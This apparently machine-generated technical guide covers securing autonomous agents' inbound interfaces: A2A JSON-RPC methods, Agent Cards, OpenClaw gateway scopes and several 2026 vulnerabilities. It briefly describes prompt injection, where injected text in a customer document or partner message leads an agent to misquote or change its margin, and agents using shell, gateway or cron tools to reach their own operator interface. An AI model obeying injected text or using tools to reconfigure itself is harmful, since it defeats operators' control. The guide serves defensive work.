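# Securing the inbound interfaces of autonomous agents: messages from other agents and operator access

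## How other agents, operators and users reach an agent

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, such as querying a database, making a payment or sending an email, and calls software tools to carry it out. When an agent runs on a network, other parties can send it requests, and each route for those requests is an inbound interface. Ordinary web security provides most of the protection for these interfaces. But unlike most web services, an agent reads natural language and may act on what it reads, and some of its callers are also agents.

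Peer agents, users and operators all have legitimate reasons to contact an agent. A peer agent is another agent, run by the same or a different organisation, that sends requests to this one. It needs to find out what the agent offers, hand over a task, answer questions about the task and collect the result. A user needs a conversation, and perhaps a record of it. Neither has any reason to change how the agent works or to see what other callers have asked of it. An operator does, because somebody has to choose the model, connect the tools, store the passwords for them, read the logs and stop the agent when it misbehaves. Operators configure, inspect and control the agent through the operator interface, which consists of a web console and a programming interface. Requests for the agent to do work are task traffic, while requests that change or control the agent are operator commands, even if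 they arrive at the same address as task traffic.

In an invented example, a freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other firms' goods, runs an agent that quotes prices. The agent looks up carriers' rates, adds the forwarder's margin and returns an offer. It has a public Agent Card, a document that describes the agent. Partner firms' agents request quotes at `/a2a`, and customers use a chat page at `/chat`. Two employees use an operator console to set the margins, connect new carriers and read past quotations. A stranger should be able to get a price on the chat page and nothing more, but one who got into the console could set the margin to zero, copy the carriers' passwords or read what every customer pays.

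### Terms from networking and security

HTTP is the protocol of the web. A client sends a request with a path, headers and often a body, and the server answers. HTTPS is HTTP inside an encrypted connection, so nobody along the way can read or alter the traffic. The server also presents a certificate, which lets the client check which domain it has reached. Ordinary HTTPS does not verify the client's identity.

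A WebSocket starts as an HTTP request and then stays open, so both sides can send messages at any time. Chat pages and consoles often use one to show an agent's output as the agent produces it.

A bearer token is a secret string that grants access to whoever presents it. The client usually sends it in the `Authorization` header, and the server cannot tell whether the sender stole it. A scope is a named permission attached to a session or token, such as read or admin.

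Loopback is the network address (127.0.0.1 or ::1) that programs on the same machine use to reach each other. Other machines cannot connect directly to a program that listens only on loopback. A program set to listen on 0.0.0.0 listens on every network connection the machine has.

A reverse proxy is a server that receives outside requests and forwards them to a program behind it. Firms use one to centralize encryption or sign-in. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the program, every forwarded request appears to come from loopback, even if it originated on another machine. The proxy can record the real origin in a header, but the program then needs a list of the proxies it can trust.

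Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. A language model receives its operator's instructions and its callers' words as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. A partner's agent with a valid token can therefore still send harmful text, perhaps without its owner's knowledge, if it has copied that text from a web page or a customer's document.

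### One JSON-RPC request, field by field

JSON-RPC is a convention for calling a named method by sending a JSON object, usually to one fixed web address. (JSON is a plain-text format for names and values.) Suppose that a manufacturer's purchasing agent wants a price from the forwarder. It makes an HTTPS request to `/a2a`, with its bearer token in a header and this in the body:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
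  "id": 41,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "m-1",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [
        {"text": "Price for 12 pallets, Rotterdam to Milan, Monday"}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of the convention. The caller picks the `id`, and the server copies it into the answer so a caller with several open requests can match each answer to its request. `method` names the operation, and `params` holds its arguments, whose form depends on the method. Here the only argument is a message with its own identifier, a role and one text part.

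In the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, `ROLE_USER` marks any message from client to server, whether a person or a program wrote it. A developer who copies this label directly into the model's conversation can give another company's agent the same standing as a user.

A successful answer carries the same `id` and a `result`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
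  "result": {
    "task": {
      "id": "t-7",
      "contextId": "c-3",
      "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED"}
    }
  }
}
```

A failed one has an `error` in its place. If the purchasing agent later asks about a task that the server does not recognise, it gets this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 42,
  "error": {"code": -32001, "message": "Task not found"}
}
```

A JSON-RPC error has a numeric code for programs and a message for people. The standard reserves the codes from -32768 to -32000 and assigns a few of them: -32700 for a body that is not valid JSON, -32600 for JSON that is not a valid request, -32601 for an unknown method, -32602 for wrong parameters and -32603 for a fault inside the server. A2A uses -32001 to -32099 for its own errors. Under the A2A specification, a server should return "Task not found" both for a task that does not exist and for one the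 caller may not see, so that a stranger who tries identifiers at random cannot learn which are real.

This format matters for access control because it puts the method name in the body. A request to cancel a task or to list all tasks would go to the same path as the request for a price, with the same kind of headers, and would differ only in what follows `method`. Corti, for example, documents a live A2A address that accepts six methods, four of which return one JSON object and two a continuing stream of events. A reverse proxy that filters by path cannot tell these operations apart, and neither can anyone who reads an access log of paths. Only code that has parsed the body can check who may call which method. If a developer registers an administrative method with the same handler, that method becomes reachable wherever the harmless ones are.

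### The objects and methods of A2A

A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, is an open standard for agents to find each other and exchange tasks. Its designers assumed that agents are opaque to each other. The purchasing agent can learn what the freight agent offers and receive its results, but has no access to its tools, memory or reasoning. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the standard to four objects and treats the rest as transport detail.

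The Agent Card is a JSON document that lists an A2A agent's name, skills, addresses, accepted authentication methods and optional capabilities, such as streaming. The card's publisher can sign it. A Task is a unit of work. It has an identifier, which the server assigns when it creates the task, as well as a status, an optional message history and eventually some output. A context identifier groups tasks and messages that belong to the same conversation.

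A Message is one communication in either direction, made up of parts. Each part holds exactly one of four things: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. An Artifact is a piece of output, such as a finished quotation. The A2A specification directs agents to return results as artifacts and to use messages to discuss the work.

A task is always in one of nine states. It is submitted once the server has acknowledged it and working while the agent is processing it. Work pauses in the input required state, when the agent needs more information, and in the authentication required state, when it needs someone's permission or credentials to continue. The final states are completed, failed, cancelled and rejected, which means the agent declined the task. The ninth state, unspecified, means the task's state is unknown.

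The table lists the six main methods by their JSON-RPC names, each with the equivalent address in another form of the protocol.

| Purpose | JSON-RPC method | HTTP+JSON address |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a task | `SendMessage` | `POST /message:send` |
| The same, with live updates | `SendStreamingMessage` | `POST /message:stream` |
| Read one task | `GetTask` | `GET /tasks/{id}` |
| List tasks | `ListTasks` | `GET /tasks` |
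| Ask for a task to stop | `CancelTask` | `POST /tasks/{id}:cancel` |
| Follow an existing task live | `SubscribeToTask` | `POST /tasks/{id}:subscribe` |

Of the remaining five methods, four manage push notifications, which are task updates that the agent posts to a callback address the caller supplies. The fifth fetches a more detailed Agent Card for authenticated callers.

The two right-hand columns belong to different bindings. A binding defines how the same operations are sent, and version 1.0 has three standard ones: JSON-RPC, HTTP+JSON and gRPC, a system for remote calls in a compact binary format. In HTTP+JSON most operations have their own path, so the inability of path filters to tell operations apart is a limitation of JSON-RPC, not of A2A as a whole. An agent may offer several bindings at once, but the A2A specification requires them to provide the same operations, equivalent results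 and the same authentication schemes. Ghumare concludes that the choice between them is operational, which seems right as far as features go. For security, however, each binding that a team enables adds another way to reach the same functions, and a check written into only one binding does not protect the others.

### From discovery to result

Suppose the purchasing agent has never dealt with the forwarder. It begins by fetching the Agent Card from a fixed path on the forwarder's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It could also have found the card in a registry, or its owner could have configured the card in advance. The card has to be readable before the caller holds any credentials. Ghumare warns against putting it behind the same sign-in as the protocol address, because new clients could not then discover the agent.

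The card lists the freight agent's interfaces in order of preference, each with an address, a binding and a protocol version. The purchasing agent uses the first one it supports, which here is JSON-RPC at `/a2a`. It also reads from the card which authentication methods the freight agent accepts. The credential comes from outside the protocol. The forwarder issued a token when the two firms signed their contract.

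Next, the purchasing agent sends the request shown above, with a header that gives the protocol version as 1.0. Under the A2A specification, a server must treat a missing version as 0.3, the older format. Not all live services follow this rule. Corti, for example, treats a missing version as 1.0, the only version it supports.

The freight agent creates task `t-7`, but it needs the pallets' weight to price them, so it moves the task to "input required" and sends a message requesting the weight. The purchasing agent replies with a second `SendMessage` that includes the task's identifier. The freight agent then computes a price, attaches the quotation as an artifact and marks the task completed. Sending a message to a finished task returns an error, so if the manufacturer then wants a price for Tuesday, its agent has to open a new task. It can place the new task in the same context so that the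 freight agent can use the earlier exchange.

The A2A specification is inconsistent about when the server should first respond to a message. Its description of `SendMessage` requires the server to return immediately, but its description of the call's settings makes the server wait until the task has ended or needs something, unless the caller has set `returnImmediately` to true. Ghumare treats waiting as the actual default and suspects it as the cause whenever an agent's calls time out. Either behavior works for a quotation that takes five seconds. For a twenty-minute job, the caller should set `returnImmediately` to true and follow the task by other means.

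The client has three ways to follow a task's progress. It can poll by calling `GetTask` periodically, which works even from behind a firewall that blocks all incoming connections. It can keep a stream open and receive each change as it happens. Or it can register a callback address for push notifications and close the connection. Push notifications reverse the usual direction, because the freight agent makes a request to an address that somebody else chose. This makes server-side request forgery (SSRF) possible, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chose, often inside the server's own private network.

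### The history of A2A, and its relation to MCP

*Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, by Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025), introduced the protocol for Google on 9 April 2025. The specification that Google hosted that May used JSON-RPC for all requests; the other bindings came later. Google donated the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, on 23 June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A that August. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) gives the donation date and dates version 1.0 to March 2026; Ghumare dates the version's freeze to 12 March. The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms* (April 2026) describes version 1.0 as the first stable specification. The 150 organisations support the protocol but do not necessarily run it. According to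 Ghumare, the project moved on 17 August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts several related standards.

Many of the names in the 2025 A2A guides have changed. According to a comparison published by the Agentic AI Foundation, `SendMessage` and related methods replaced `tasks/send` and `message/send`, and the card moved from `agent.json` to `agent-card.json`. Filters and log searches written for the old names will miss the new ones.

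The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a separate standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. The freight agent might use MCP to query a carrier's rate database while it works on a task that came in through A2A. Google describes the two protocols as complementary, with MCP for tools and A2A for coordination between agents. But a developer can wrap a whole agent as an MCP tool, and another agent can then send it work without using an Agent Card. MCP messages also follow JSON-RPC, so the method name is again in the body. If the forwarder also offered its quotations through MCP, the MCP address would be another inbound interface for peer agents and would need the same protection as `/a2a`.

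### The OpenClaw gateway

A2A covers task traffic and leaves the operator interface to whoever builds the agent. OpenClaw, for example, serves its operator interface from its gateway, an always-running process that also receives messages and runs the agent. People host OpenClaw themselves, on a personal computer or a rented server, and talk to it through messaging services such as Slack, Telegram and Discord. In early 2026 researchers found large numbers of OpenClaw gateways exposed to the internet.

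OpenClaw's documentation page *Network exposure* describes a gateway that serves WebSocket and HTTP on one port, 18789 by default. The web console, called the Control UI, is at the root path. The same port has endpoints where other programs can send the agent work, an endpoint for invoking tools, and routes that plugins add, including one for administrative calls. It also serves small web pages that the agent has written, and OpenClaw advises operators to treat these as untrusted content.

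On an ordinary machine, the gateway listens only on loopback by default. In a container (an isolated package in which many people run server software), it listens on every network interface by default, because port forwarding into the container would otherwise fail. Whether outsiders can reach it then depends on how the operator has configured the container's network. The gateway requires authentication by default in both cases, and setup generates a bearer token even if the gateway listens only on loopback. A browser that opens the console also goes through device pairing, in which the operator approves that browser or device, identified by its own cryptographic key. The gateway automatically approves pairing for direct connections from loopback.

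The single port matters more because the shared token does not limit each caller to the access it needs. OpenClaw describes HTTP access with this token as "effectively all-or-nothing operator access". Anyone who presents the token gets all operator scopes, including administration, even if they request narrower ones. A script that holds the token only to send the agent occasional questions could also reconfigure the agent.

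This design is defensible for one person with one agent, since the user and the operator are the same person. It would not suit the forwarder, whose partners need to send tasks, because a partner who held such a token could also open the console and change the margins. OpenClaw tells operators not to share these credentials with callers they do not trust, and to run separate gateways for parties who do not trust one another.

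## Listing the routes and separating operator commands from tasks

A team can't protect a route it hasn't listed. The freight forwarder's team would remember the Agent Card, `/a2a`, `/chat` and the console because they set those up deliberately. The agent's framework adds other routes, and plugins and the hosting platform may add more. Anyone reviewing a design should ask for the full list before asking how each route checks its callers.

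### Making the list

The list should come from the running system, since design documents tend to omit whatever a plugin or a default setting opened.

1. On each machine and in each container, list the ports on which a process accepts connections, and the network address it uses for each.
2. For each port, print the server's table of routes with all plugins loaded.
3. Where one address carries many operations, as with JSON-RPC or a WebSocket, give each method its own line.
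4. Add every permission by which someone can edit the agent through its hosting platform.
5. Beside each line, write the intended caller, the credential that the server checks and the worst effect of one hostile request.
6. Send each route a harmless request with no credential, then one with a credential that should fail, and correct the list where the answers contradict it.

The worst effect listed for each route should assume that the sender holds a valid credential, because tokens leak and partners' agents can pass on injected text. If the route starts an agent run, the entry has to cover everything the agent's tools can do in that run. For example, if the agent has a shell tool, a sender can use an endpoint meant for asking questions to run commands on the server.

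The table applies this to the freight agent, assuming the forwarder built it on a general framework with the usual extras. It groups methods that have the same caller, credential and worst effect.

| Route | Intended caller | Credential | Worst effect of one hostile request |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/.well-known/agent-card.json` | Anyone | None | Disclosure of anything the team put in the card by mistake |
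| `/a2a`, task methods | Partner agents | A token for each partner | Injected text that leads the agent to a ruinous quote or to another partner's prices |
| `/a2a`, push notification methods | Partner agents | The same token | A request from the server to an address inside the forwarder's network |
| `/chat` | Customers | None | The same as for task methods, but from a stranger |
| `/console` and its WebSocket | Two employees | Employee sign-in | Margins at zero, or theft of the carriers' passwords |
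| `/console/bootstrap` | The console page, in an employee's browser | Employee sign-in | Disclosure of settings |
| `/health` | The hosting platform | None | Disclosure of versions or error messages |
| `/v1/chat/completions` | The forwarder's own scripts | A token for scripts | An agent run with all the authority that the token carries |
| `/tools/invoke` | The forwarder's own scripts | A token for scripts | Direct use of a tool, without the model |
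| `/hooks/rates` | Carriers' systems | A signature or token for each carrier | False rates, or a run that starts from injected text |
| `/plugins/...` | Depends on the plugin | The plugin's own check | Anything the plugin can do inside the process |
| `/admin/rpc` | Employees' maintenance scripts | Operator credential | A change to any setting |
| Edit permission on the hosting platform | Developers | Cloud account | Replacement of the agent's instructions or code |

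### Routes that teams forget

The path `/v1/chat/completions` comes from OpenAI's API. Many frameworks copy it so that existing programs can call an agent as if it were a model. The likeness is misleading because an agent may act on the request, while a model only returns text. OpenClaw's all-or-nothing rule for the shared token also covers this endpoint.

Hosting platforms use health checks to determine whether to restart a process, and often send no credential with them. OpenClaw answers its overall health, readiness and startup checks without authentication but limits what the answers contain. This is a reasonable compromise if the answers reveal no versions, hostnames or error text. Announcements on the local network need the same scrutiny. OpenClaw's optional discovery feature broadcasts the remote login port and a file path containing the username in full mode, but omits both in minimal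 mode.

Bootstrap configuration is the set of values that a console page loads when it starts. A developer can easily leave this request unauthenticated because it happens so early. OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, reproduces the advisory for such a flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-44994. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a shared public catalogue, and a GHSA number identifies one in GitHub's advisories.) The route that supplied the Control UI's bootstrap configuration skipped the gateway's authentication check, so anyone who could reach the port could read the configuration without a token, even when authentication was switched on. The response could include fields meant only for signed-in sessions. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.4.21, and version 2026.4.22 put the route behind the same check as the console's other reads.

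The advisory rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and OSV's *CVE-2026-44994* (2026) rates it 6.3, both medium severity. The attacker could read data but not change it. Sending one unauthenticated request to each route would have revealed the flaw, which is the reason for step 6 above.

A webhook is an address to which another service posts a message when something happens. OpenClaw's webhooks can start an agent run, and the sender authenticates with a webhook token. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes CVE-2026-53814, in which a run started this way could use a bundled command-line program that received the owner's authority over tools, so someone with only the webhook token could use tools reserved for the owner. The proof of concept created a scheduled job, which persists after the run ends. The flaw required an enabled webhook and a bundled command-line program that the run could select. Version 2026.5.20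 fixed it.

Plugin routes led to a worse flaw. OpenClaw lets some plugins do their own authentication, because an outside service that posts to a webhook cannot present a gateway token. Averlon's *GHSA-xw77-45gv-p728* attributes the flaw to the gateway, which carried out these plugins' calls to run a subagent as an invented operator with broad administrative scopes, regardless of who had sent the original request. An unauthenticated outsider could therefore delete sessions, read their data or start the agent. The flaw affected versions from 2026.3.7 until 2026.3.11 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-32916* (2026) rates it 9.2, critical.

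In both cases, the caller ended up with more authority than the credential carried, even when the route's credential check worked as intended. For any route that starts a run or calls another component, the list therefore also needs to include the authority with which that work runs.

### What a filter would have to read

If a developer at the forwarder registered a `SetMargin` method beside `SendMessage` at `/a2a`, a firewall that filters by path would let partners reach both. To tell them apart, the filter would have to decrypt the connection, hold the complete body, parse it as JSON and check the `method` field against a list. The list should contain the methods partners may call, and the filter should reject all others. If the list contained forbidden methods instead, the filter would let through any method added in a later release until someone updated the list.

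The filter also has to interpret the body exactly as the server does. If an object contains `method` twice, some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so the filter should refuse such a body. A batch, which is a JSON array of several calls, would defeat a filter that looks for only one method name. Operators should send a batch to a test copy of their A2A server to find out whether it accepts them. If partners don't need batches, the filter can refuse every body that is an array at the top level. Otherwise it has to check each call and refuse the whole body if any call is forbidden, because the server would run that call along with the rest.

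On a WebSocket, a path filter sees only the HTTP request that opens the connection. Every later command travels as a message inside it.

Even the method name may not be enough to determine which permissions a call needs. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* documents several methods whose required permissions depend on their arguments. Reading the voice settings requires the read scope, but the same call with `includeSecrets` set to true also requires a scope for secrets. Sending a chat message requires the write scope, and if the message is a `/config set` command, the sender also needs the admin scope. A network filter would have to parse chat commands to enforce that rule.

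A filter that reads request bodies can still reduce the number of requests that reach the server, but the code that carries out each method needs its own check. Having a filter is also a poor reason to leave operator commands at the task address.

### One listener with scopes

The cheapest arrangement serves every route from one port. The server attaches scopes to each session and checks them before it runs a method. OpenClaw works this way, and these are its main scopes:

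| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `operator.read` | Status, logs, lists and session history |
| `operator.sessions.write` | Reading visible sessions, and starting or continuing one's own |
| `operator.write` | Sending messages and invoking tools across the gateway |
| `operator.approvals` | Approving commands and plugin actions |
| `operator.pairing` | Managing paired devices |
| `operator.admin` | Everything, including configuration and updates |

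OpenClaw can also give named people roles that cap their scopes, so a role can remove permissions but never add them. A guest role might let someone work in their own sessions, view other people's, and run tools only in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine.

None of this limits the shared token or password, which still carries full operator rights over HTTP. OpenClaw honours narrower scopes when a reverse proxy has identified the caller, or on a private route without authentication. In both cases, a request without the scope header gets the normal default set unless a role limits it. An operator who wants least privilege therefore has to use named identities and roles. Having a script request narrower scopes does not limit what someone who steals its token can do.

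CVE-2026-22172 let some clients grant themselves scopes in OpenClaw. A client can declare the scopes it wants during the WebSocket handshake. GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026) explains that OpenClaw kept the declared scopes, without tying them to anything on the server, for certain connections that presented the shared token or password but no device identity. A program with the shared secret could therefore declare `operator.admin` and perform operations reserved for administrators. Versions up to 2026.3.11 were vulnerable. From version 2026.3.12, for shared-secret connections other than the Control UI, the gateway clears scopes that nothing on the server supports.

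NVD's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, carries a critical score of 9.4 from the security firm VulnCheck. Despite that score, only an attacker who already had the shared token or password could exploit the flaw. The fix also changes less than the score suggests because, according to OpenClaw's documentation of October 2026, the same secret still gives full operator rights over HTTP. Someone who steals it and can reach the HTTP endpoints doesn't need the WebSocket flaw.

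OpenClaw had a related flaw in the mode where a reverse proxy signs people in. According to GitLab's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* (2026), it accepted the scopes a console declared before any approved pairing or proxy authorization had limited them. The flaw affected every version before 2026.5.18. The entry excludes consoles that use a shared secret, because OpenClaw treats those as trusted operators by design.

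Other errors arose where one part of the program did not repeat a check that another part made. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) concerns a chat command that changes who may message the agent. Only administrators should be able to run it, but until version 2026.3.24 the code did not check for this, and the write scope was enough. According to GitLab, comparable commands in the same program already distinguished the write and administrator scopes. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026), rated low severity with a score of 2.0, describes plugin routes that gave write access when only read access was requested.

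These reports make it hard to rely on scopes as the only barrier between callers who do not trust each other. OpenClaw describes scopes as a guardrail within one trusted group of operators, "not hostile multi-tenant isolation". For example, anyone with `operator.read` can read the retained records of who ran what across the gateway, even if their role limits which of other people's sessions they can see. The reports do not prove that OpenClaw's code is unusually bad, because a popular open-source program attracts researchers and the project publishes what they find.

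A better design assigns scopes on the server. PraisonAI, another agent framework, looks up each token's scopes in its own configuration, so the client doesn't declare them. But by default, every client that authenticates gets all scopes, which removes much of the benefit unless the operator configures a scope policy.

### Separate listeners and credentials

The forwarder could instead serve `/a2a` and `/chat` from one port, and the console and maintenance scripts from another that partners cannot reach. Each listener would register only its own methods and keep its own list of valid credentials. Even if a partner managed to connect to the console, the partner's token would fail because the console's listener would have no record of it.

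This separation keeps many scope errors from exposing operator commands. If the server fails to check a scope on the task listener, the caller gains access to another task method, such as one that reads a different partner's quotation. That is still a serious leak, but the caller cannot reach `SetMargin` because the task listener does not offer it. The separation does not help if code behind the task listener can call operator functions internally. OpenClaw's plugin flaw was of this kind, and a second port alone would not have stopped it.

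This split adds modest upkeep. The team has to configure a second port, rotate a second set of credentials and maintain a private route for employees, but it still has only one program to update. An OpenClaw gateway has a single port, so this split isn't possible within it. A reverse proxy can be set to forward only selected paths, but a caller behind it who holds the shared token would still have an operator's credential.

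### Separate processes or hosts

Separate listeners don't stop an attacker who takes over the process, for instance through a flaw in a file parser. Both listeners share the process's memory, so the attacker can read the operator's credentials and call any function. To limit this, the forwarder can run the quoting agent and the console as separate processes, under different operating system accounts or on different machines. The quoting process's database account can read margins and write quotations, but only the console's account can change margins. A compromised quoting process could still send bad quotes and steal any carrier passwords it holds, but it would not have permission to change the configuration.

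OpenClaw recommends that parties who need strong separation use separate gateways under separate operating system users or on separate hosts. This separates the gateways from each other, but does not separate the operator interface from the task routes within each one. If the forwarder built its service on OpenClaw, it would need a small A2A server in front of the partners' gateway. Partners would hold tokens for that server, and only the server would hold the gateway's secret. An attacker who took over the A2A server would gain operator control of the partners' gateway but not of the employees' gateway.

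The split also has to hold where the code runs. In July 2026, the security firm Varonis published *Rogue Agent*, its own account of a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer service agents. Developers define an agent's workflow in a playbook, which can include blocks of Python code. All the agents with such blocks in one cloud project shared a single execution environment that Google managed. The code ran without restrictions and could overwrite the file that executed every agent's blocks.

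Permission to update a single agent's playbooks was therefore enough to alter the environment for the others. An attacker could read conversations, dictate replies and ask customers for their passwords while posing as the agent. The attacker could then restore the original code block, which would make the console look normal while the altered file stayed in place. The customer's logs did not record the change. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw before then.

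Varonis writes that attackers could control every agent in a project, but its description of the cause limits this to agents that used code blocks. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports more cautiously that an attacker could interfere with other agents "in some cases". Varonis sells monitoring products and tested only its own cloud environment, though Google's fixes support the central finding. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attack did not involve fooling the model. It began with an ordinary developer permission, so step 4 of the procedure includes edit permissions in the list of routes.

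Google patched a different Dialogflow CX flaw on 15 March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes it to a missing authorization check on playbook imports. A user with certain roles could potentially take over the whole project.

Broad cloud permissions can also undo process separation. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, studied agents on Google's Vertex AI platform and exploited the default permissions of one service agent, an account that the platform uses to act on a customer's behalf. The researchers gained privileged access to data in the customer's project, and to restricted software images and source code in one of Google's own projects.

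Separate processes take the most work to run, because the team has to deploy, monitor and patch two services and keep their versions compatible. The connection between them is also another route to list in the inventory. Separate hosts add another machine to pay for and maintain.

| | One listener with scopes | Separate listeners and credentials | Separate processes or hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen peer token | Tasks only if every scope check works; full control if the token is a shared operator secret | That partner's tasks | That partner's tasks |
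| Bug in scope checking | Possibly full operator control | More task methods or other partners' data; operator control if internal calls raise authority | More task methods or other partners' data |
| Compromised agent process | Everything | Everything | What that process and its accounts can reach |
| Running cost | One port and one program | A second port, credential store and private route | A second service to deploy, patch and monitor |

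One listener is enough for someone who runs an agent alone and gives nobody else a credential. The forwarder issues tokens to other firms, so it should at least use separate listeners. Its agent also works with carriers' passwords and can receive text from strangers, so separate processes seem worth the overhead.

### Whether the agent can reach its own operator interface

All of these designs can fail if the agent has a tool for changing its own configuration. A customer could then upload a document containing an instruction to lower the margin, and the agent would carry out an operator command for someone without an operator credential.

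OpenClaw's agents have such tools, including `gateway`, which controls the gateway, and `cron`, which creates scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* explains that tools inside a gateway send their requests straight to its internal router without opening a network connection. These requests therefore bypass any firewall. The router still applies method scopes and approval rules, so safety depends on the authority it assigns to each run.

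Restrictions on owner-only tools have failed before. OSV's *GHSA-jr6x-2q95-fh2g* (2026) describes a flaw in which a caller with the write scope could start an agent run and, through it, use the `gateway` and `cron` tools, which OpenClaw reserves for the owner. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.26, and version 2026.3.1 fixed it. OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026) describes a narrower case, in which a non-owner could reach some owner-only gateway actions from an authenticated direct-message session.

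Programs can also call OpenClaw's tools directly over HTTP, at `/tools/invoke`. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) reports that this endpoint did not at first block the tools that start agent sessions or send messages into them, so a caller with the gateway's credential could create and control sessions. OpenClaw now denies those tools there by default, along with `gateway`, `cron` and tools that rewrite or move files. An operator can take tools off the deny list, but even then only the owner can call `gateway` and `cron` through the endpoint.

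General-purpose tools offer less obvious routes to operator access, which remain open even if the `gateway` tool is removed. A shell tool that runs under the same account as the gateway can read the operator token from a configuration file and then connect over loopback. A browser tool may be able to open the console, and a file tool may be able to edit the settings directly.

The team should start by giving the freight agent only the tools it needs to look up rates, calculate prices and write quotations. This excludes a shell, a general browser and anything that changes settings. If a later task needs a shell, the shell should run in a sandbox with no network route to the console, under an account that cannot read the operator's credentials or write the configuration. An employee should have to approve any change to margins or tools in the console, where the agent cannot give the approval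 itself.

The sandbox also needs checking, because some features may run outside it. OpenClaw's required sandbox confines a session's shell and file tools. By default, however, OpenClaw's Code Mode runs code in the gateway process, and external command-line agents use their own tools on the gateway's host. OpenClaw's instructions are to configure both Code Mode and these agents before admitting anyone the operator does not trust with that host.

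The team can test the result on a copy of the system that holds no real credentials. With all the agent's tools switched on, someone should try, from inside its tool environment, to connect to the console's port on every address of the machine, read the operator token and change a harmless setting. All three attempts should fail, and the team should repeat the test after each upgrade or new plugin.

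## Publishing and checking Agent Cards

Anyone can fetch the forwarder's Agent Card, so the team has to decide what the card should reveal. Partners must judge whether to believe it, because their agents will send tasks, and perhaps customers' data, to the address it lists.

### What to put in a public card

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires eight fields: a name, a description, a version, the supported interfaces, the capabilities, the default input and output formats, and the skills. This short card for the freight agent adds the provider and the authentication scheme:

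```json
{
  "name": "Freight Quote Agent",
  "description": "Quotes prices for road freight within Europe.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Forwarding",
    "url": "https://forwarder.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://forwarder.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": true,
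    "pushNotifications": true,
    "extendedAgentCard": true
  },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerToken": {
      "httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}
    }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "quote-road-freight",
    "name": "Road freight quotation",
    "description": "Returns a price for a route, load and date.",
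    "tags": ["freight", "quotation"],
    "examples": ["Price for 12 pallets, Rotterdam to Milan, Monday"]
  }]
}
```

The example leaves out `securityRequirements`, which specifies which of the listed schemes a caller must use. The specification's field list uses that name, but its sample card uses `security`, so a team should generate the field with one of the project's software libraries instead of copying the sample. Ghumare recommends opening a new card in the A2A Inspector, a web tool that validates an agent's responses, before writing code to carry out tasks.

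A stranger can use even this card to learn who runs the agent, where to send requests and what kind of credential to steal. The `pushNotifications` value shows that the server will send requests to addresses its callers supply. The example prompt shows how to phrase a request that the agent is likely to accept.

A careless description can reveal much more. In *Safeguarding AI Agents*, published by Palo Alto Networks, Fu, Chen and colleagues invent an example that names a storage location for salary spreadsheets, an internal analytics address and an administrator's token. It contains no password, but an attacker who read it would know what to look for and where. Even their example of an ordinary card names the framework behind the agent, which would help an attacker look up known flaws.

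Each line of the card should help a prospective partner decide whether or how to call the agent. The freight card should therefore omit carriers, the margin formula, the database and the console. Someone who tries common paths could still find the console, so it needs its own protection.

Clients can also keep using a faulty card after it has been corrected, because the A2A specification encourages them to cache cards and they only learn of a change when they fetch the card again. Fu and colleagues suggest an automated check before release that developers have raised the version number if they changed the card. If a published card contained a secret, the team should replace the secret as well as the card.

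### The card for authenticated callers

An extended card can hold details that only partners need. The freight agent's public card sets `extendedAgentCard` to true, so a partner can call `GetExtendedAgentCard` with its token. The extended card might describe a skill for contract rates and state how many quotations the partner may request each hour. The A2A specification requires the server to authenticate this call and allows it to return different cards to different callers. The client should use the extended card instead of the public one for the rest of its authenticated session, or until the card's version changes.

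If the extended card's contents differ by partner, a shared cache must not store them, or one partner could receive another's terms. The card should also omit internal addresses and credentials, because a partner's token can leak and the partner's agent may copy the whole card into a model's prompt or a log.

Some agents should have no public card. A mid-2025 version of the A2A Project's *agent discovery* page lists internal addresses and sensitive skills among the details that need protection, and recommends access control on the address that serves the card. This is sensible for an agent that only employees use. It doesn't conflict with Ghumare's advice to leave a public agent's card open. The forwarder could serve an internal agent's card only on its private network.

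### Signing a card

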